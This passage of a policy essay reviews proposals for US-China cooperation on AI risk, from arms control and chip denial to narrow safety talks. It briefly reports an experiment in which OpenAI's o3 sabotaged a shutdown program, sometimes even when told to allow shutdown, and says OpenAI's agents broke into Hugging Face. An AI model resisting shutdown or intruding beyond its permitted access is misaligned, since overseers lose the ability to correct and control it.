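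Their prediction is most convincing for a ban on military AI. A limit on all large training runs would avoid half the problem, because inspectors would not have to tell military models from civilian ones. But inspectors inside a data centre could still learn secrets, and the limit would also restrict civilian work that both governments want. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead. Two governments could agree not to use AI against each other's power grids, for example, and judge compliance by what happens to the grids, but they would discover a violation only after the damage was done.

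### Arms control as the basis for détente

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison called for American and Chinese leaders to discuss AI arms control in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had found "islands of shared interests" while each was trying to defeat the other, including keeping nuclear weapons away from terrorists and additional countries. Kissinger and Allison thought that the United States and China, as the only two countries able to train the most advanced models, had a similar interest and little time to act on it.

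Kissinger and Allison also identified three weaknesses in the comparison with nuclear weapons. Companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count missiles but cannot easily observe software. And AI advances too quickly for negotiations that last decades. They therefore proposed starting with a private conversation between the presidents and an advisory group of scientists, and leaving an international agency for later. They dismissed calls for a pause or a world authority because no great power had ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival.

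Ferguson wants an AI arms control agreement to be the foundation of a new détente. He admits that Moscow was not ready to discuss limits until it had caught up in strategic weapons. But he argues that Beijing should negotiate now because it is behind, and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. He also thinks Washington has reason to accept restraint, since it already spends more on interest than on defence and can hardly afford an uncontrolled arms race. The two countries would then use their joint lead to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading.

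The early history of nuclear arms control offers little support for Ferguson's view on this point. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would control all atomic weapons, including its own. The Soviet Union, which was far behind, rejected the plan and built a bomb within three years. China also seems unwilling to consider arms control before it reaches parity, according to Vaynman and Volpe. A rule to stop models like Mythos from spreading could easily come too late, because Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months of April 2026.

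Ferguson's proposal allows cooperation before détente, but it starts with one of the hardest possible agreements. If he is right about the danger but wrong about Beijing's willingness, his plan gives the two governments nothing easier to try.

### The case for denial

Dodge and Hochberg think that an AI arms control agreement would bind only the United States, because American courts and agencies would enforce it at home while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese developers ignored it. They expect Beijing to favour limits because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down. They want Washington to deny China the inputs to AI instead, including chips, chipmaking tools, rented computing power and skilled people. They cite estimates that control over these inputs could last five to ten years.

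The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that cheating is a real danger. But Moscow generally stayed within the missile ceilings that American satellites could check, so the record of Soviet cheating is a much better reason to avoid promises that nobody can verify than to avoid all limits. Dodge and Hochberg reply that AI is impossible to verify. Most of that argument is in the middle section of their article, which they say Claude largely wrote from a conversation with one of them.

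Denial also depends on tracking chips. Dodge and Hochberg describe servers that allegedly reached buyers under false pretences, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. They use these cases to show how hard a treaty would be to enforce, but the same evasion also weakens denial, the policy they prefer. Arms control inspectors inside China might even find chips that American export officials could not.

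Dodge and Hochberg's proposal does least about accidents, because a large American lead would not protect Americans from an American system that nobody could shut down. They cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a program meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the program in seven. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is extremely important, but they also want the United States to develop AI as quickly as possible.

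### Narrow talks and safety in parallel

Several researchers want talks that avoid arms control. Singer would limit them to extreme risks and begin with how to test for them. He compares this to crash-testing cars, except that developers keep changing AI models after release. The two sides could discuss how to organise a "red team", a group that tries to make a model misbehave. They should not share the prompts that extract sensitive data, or specialist biological knowledge that would make a model more dangerous.

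Singer's best evidence that such talks are possible is the change in Chinese research since 2024. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. This shows that Chinese scientists take the subject seriously, but not that Chinese diplomats will leave chips out of the talks, which was the difficulty in Geneva.

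In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own models safer because that serves its own interests, whatever the other does. Officials would exchange methods and explain their rules, but neither side would have to trust the other or sign anything binding. Although an American official could not take a Chinese counterpart's word that a test was under way, Sheehan thinks a detailed conversation soon reveals whether the other side has thought hard about a risk.

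He accepts that some safety techniques also make models more capable. If a technique made a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it. If a Chinese developer's models had a 4 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that reached the United States, and "25 per cent safer" meant cutting that chance by a quarter, the technique would reduce it to 3 per cent. Most American officials would surely accept a slightly more capable Chinese model in return. But nobody can measure either percentage with much confidence, and the effect on capability may appear only after the Chinese developer has improved the technique.

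Sheehan thinks American officials could also learn from how Chinese regulators make companies register and test their models. He points out that China has done this for several years without greatly slowing innovation. He does not want Washington to copy China's controls on speech.

MacCarthy and Schonander adopt Sheehan's idea and want regular meetings between technical experts from government agencies. Discussion of red lines and limits on releasing models would wait until confidence had grown. In July 2026 they considered the crisis mechanism proposed by the industry analyst Paul Triolo too ambitious. Under his proposal, the two governments would define red lines for subjects such as hacking and biological weapons. Two months later the governments agreed to set up the incident channel. It lacks Triolo's red lines and may not be working yet, but MacCarthy and Schonander seem to have been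 too cautious about how soon the two sides would agree on some form of crisis communication.

### Chips for safety

Singer, Sheehan and MacCarthy and Schonander all reject "chips for safety", the trade of looser chip controls for stronger Chinese safety measures.

Sheehan's reason would hold even if the chips had no military value. AI developers do not yet know how to keep increasingly powerful models safe, so progress depends on people who want to solve the problem. A government that runs tests only to get chips will do the minimum. If Chinese officials want only the chips, Sheehan thinks the Americans should walk away. Beijing could also abandon its safety measures after receiving chips that Washington could not take back.

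Keeping the subjects apart would restrict Washington too. MacCarthy and Schonander say that American officials should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI, for example by pressing China to stop releasing open models. By contrast, Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants both tighter export controls to preserve the largest possible American lead and safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development, with modest constraints on the United States. He would negotiate the two separately, though Beijing could easily see them as one policy.

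### Chinese arguments for separation

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, is among the clearest Chinese advocates of separating AI risk from the rivalry. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao wants the two countries to "decouple the governance of risks from the competition over capabilities". Xiao argues that distrust makes cooperation more urgent, because a government that fears its rival may mistake a malfunction for an attack.

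*Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) explains why this position is hard to hold in China. Officials there, like the Chinese military writers who put trust before contact, more often see trust as a condition for cooperation than as a result of it. Each side also judges any proposal first by whether it would help the other, as Grieco's theory predicts. Xiao does not expect real trust to develop and argues that the two countries would instead need a shared understanding of particular dangers, which is close to Sheehan's view.

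By September Xiao had attached some conditions. Xiao (2026) writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that progress probably requires "a minimum level of mutual confidence", and that it would help if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, which has let the United States set most of the terms.

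Other Chinese commentators, such as Global Times in its attack on Amodei's essay, treat chip controls and safety cooperation as parts of one containment plan. But in 2026 Xi still discussed AI with Trump on the day the November chip rule took effect, which does not fit the claim that the controls make cooperation impossible. Xiao's milder claim that such measures make technical work harder is more plausible, and the uncertainty about whether the November expert session took place may support it.

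### Which subjects are easiest to separate

The subjects under discussion are all called "risks," but they differ greatly. The ranking below depends on how closely the two governments' interests align, how far cooperation would strengthen the other side, and what it would reveal.

| Subject | Shared interest | What a rival might gain from cooperation | How separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by terrorists | Strong | Little, if nobody shares instructions for weapons | Most |
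| Testing methods | Strong | Clues about how to build the abilities under test | Largely |
| Loss of control | Strong, if both take the danger seriously | Knowledge of weaknesses, and more reliable models | Partly |
| Military use | Narrow: avoiding accidents and escalation | Knowledge of weapons and plans | Only for a few rules |
| Limits on computing power | Disputed | Time to catch up, or an advantage from cheating | Least |

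Misuse by terrorists comes first because neither government wants an extremist group to use AI to make a virus. Biological misuse is easier to separate from rivalry than hacking is, since both governments have hackers. Xiao also calls misuse by non-state groups perhaps the most promising area for cooperation, and suggests that the two countries name types of infrastructure that deserve special protection. Both countries would benefit from better safeguards on open models, but a ban on releasing those models would not benefit them equally.

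The risk of sharing testing methods depends on how much detail is shared. General advice on how to organise a test gives away much less than the questions used to check whether a model can design a pathogen. If the details seem too risky to share, Sheehan suggests that officials discuss only their broad approach.

Some measures against **loss of control** are easier to separate from rivalry than others. Governments can warn each other of accidents and compare research without slowing their own companies. According to Xiao, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face, which shows that one country's tools can help with the other's accidents. Delaying a powerful model until researchers know how to control it is far harder to separate, since the country that waits may lose its lead.

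**Military use** of AI offers a few openings for cooperation, mainly on rules of conduct such as human control over nuclear weapons and possibly a list of forbidden targets for AI-assisted hacking. Broader limits would run into the "dead zone" and would have to keep up with armies that want each new model quickly. Ferguson quotes a plan by Shyam Sankar, of the American software company Palantir, to deploy models within 30 days of their public release.

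Limits on computing power are the hardest to separate from rivalry because every use of AI requires it. The United States already restricts China's supply, so a cap would require the two governments to agree on a resource they are competing for.

Xiao would also give high priority to protecting children and helping workers who lose their jobs to AI. Neither government has much to fear from sharing ideas about schools or retraining, so success there would be weak evidence that the two countries can cooperate on a dangerous model.

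### Which level each author means

Much of the disagreement shrinks once each proposal has a place among the five levels of cooperation.

| Author | Main proposal | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Kissinger and Allison | Talks between leaders, then an international framework | 1 now, higher levels later |
| Ferguson | AI arms control and a ban on spreading the most dangerous models | 4 and 5 |
| Singer | Narrow talks on extreme risks and how to test for them | 1 and 3 |
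| Sheehan | Each side improves safety for its own reasons and shares methods | 1 and 3 |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Regular technical exchange, perhaps with urgent contact between meetings | 1 and 3, possibly 2 |
| Xiao | Technical work, emergency contacts and some voluntary restraints | 1 to 3, parts of 4 |
| Dodge and Hochberg | Denial of chips and other inputs | None |

None of these authors wants AI cooperation to wait for a general détente. Ferguson hopes an AI agreement can become the basis for one, and Xiao asks for much less than a détente. Singer, Sheehan, and MacCarthy and Schonander design their proposals to work without one. Dodge and Hochberg's warning about cheating applies mainly to the fourth and fifth levels, so a reader could accept it and still support Singer's talks on testing.

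Dodge and Hochberg would also object to some lower-level cooperation. They cite Atoms for Peace, the American programme announced in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology, and say that some of its knowledge and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. This is a fair warning about sharing technology, but it applies less to an accident alert, which need not reveal how to build anything.

The argument for modest cooperation has a different weakness. Sheehan acknowledges that safety in parallel might not be enough. Suppose developers in both countries concluded that their next models were too dangerous to train. Better tests would help them see the danger but would not assure either government that the other country's developers had stopped. The two governments would then need the kind of verified limit that Ferguson wants and that Dodge and Hochberg think impossible, and they might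 have only months to negotiate it.
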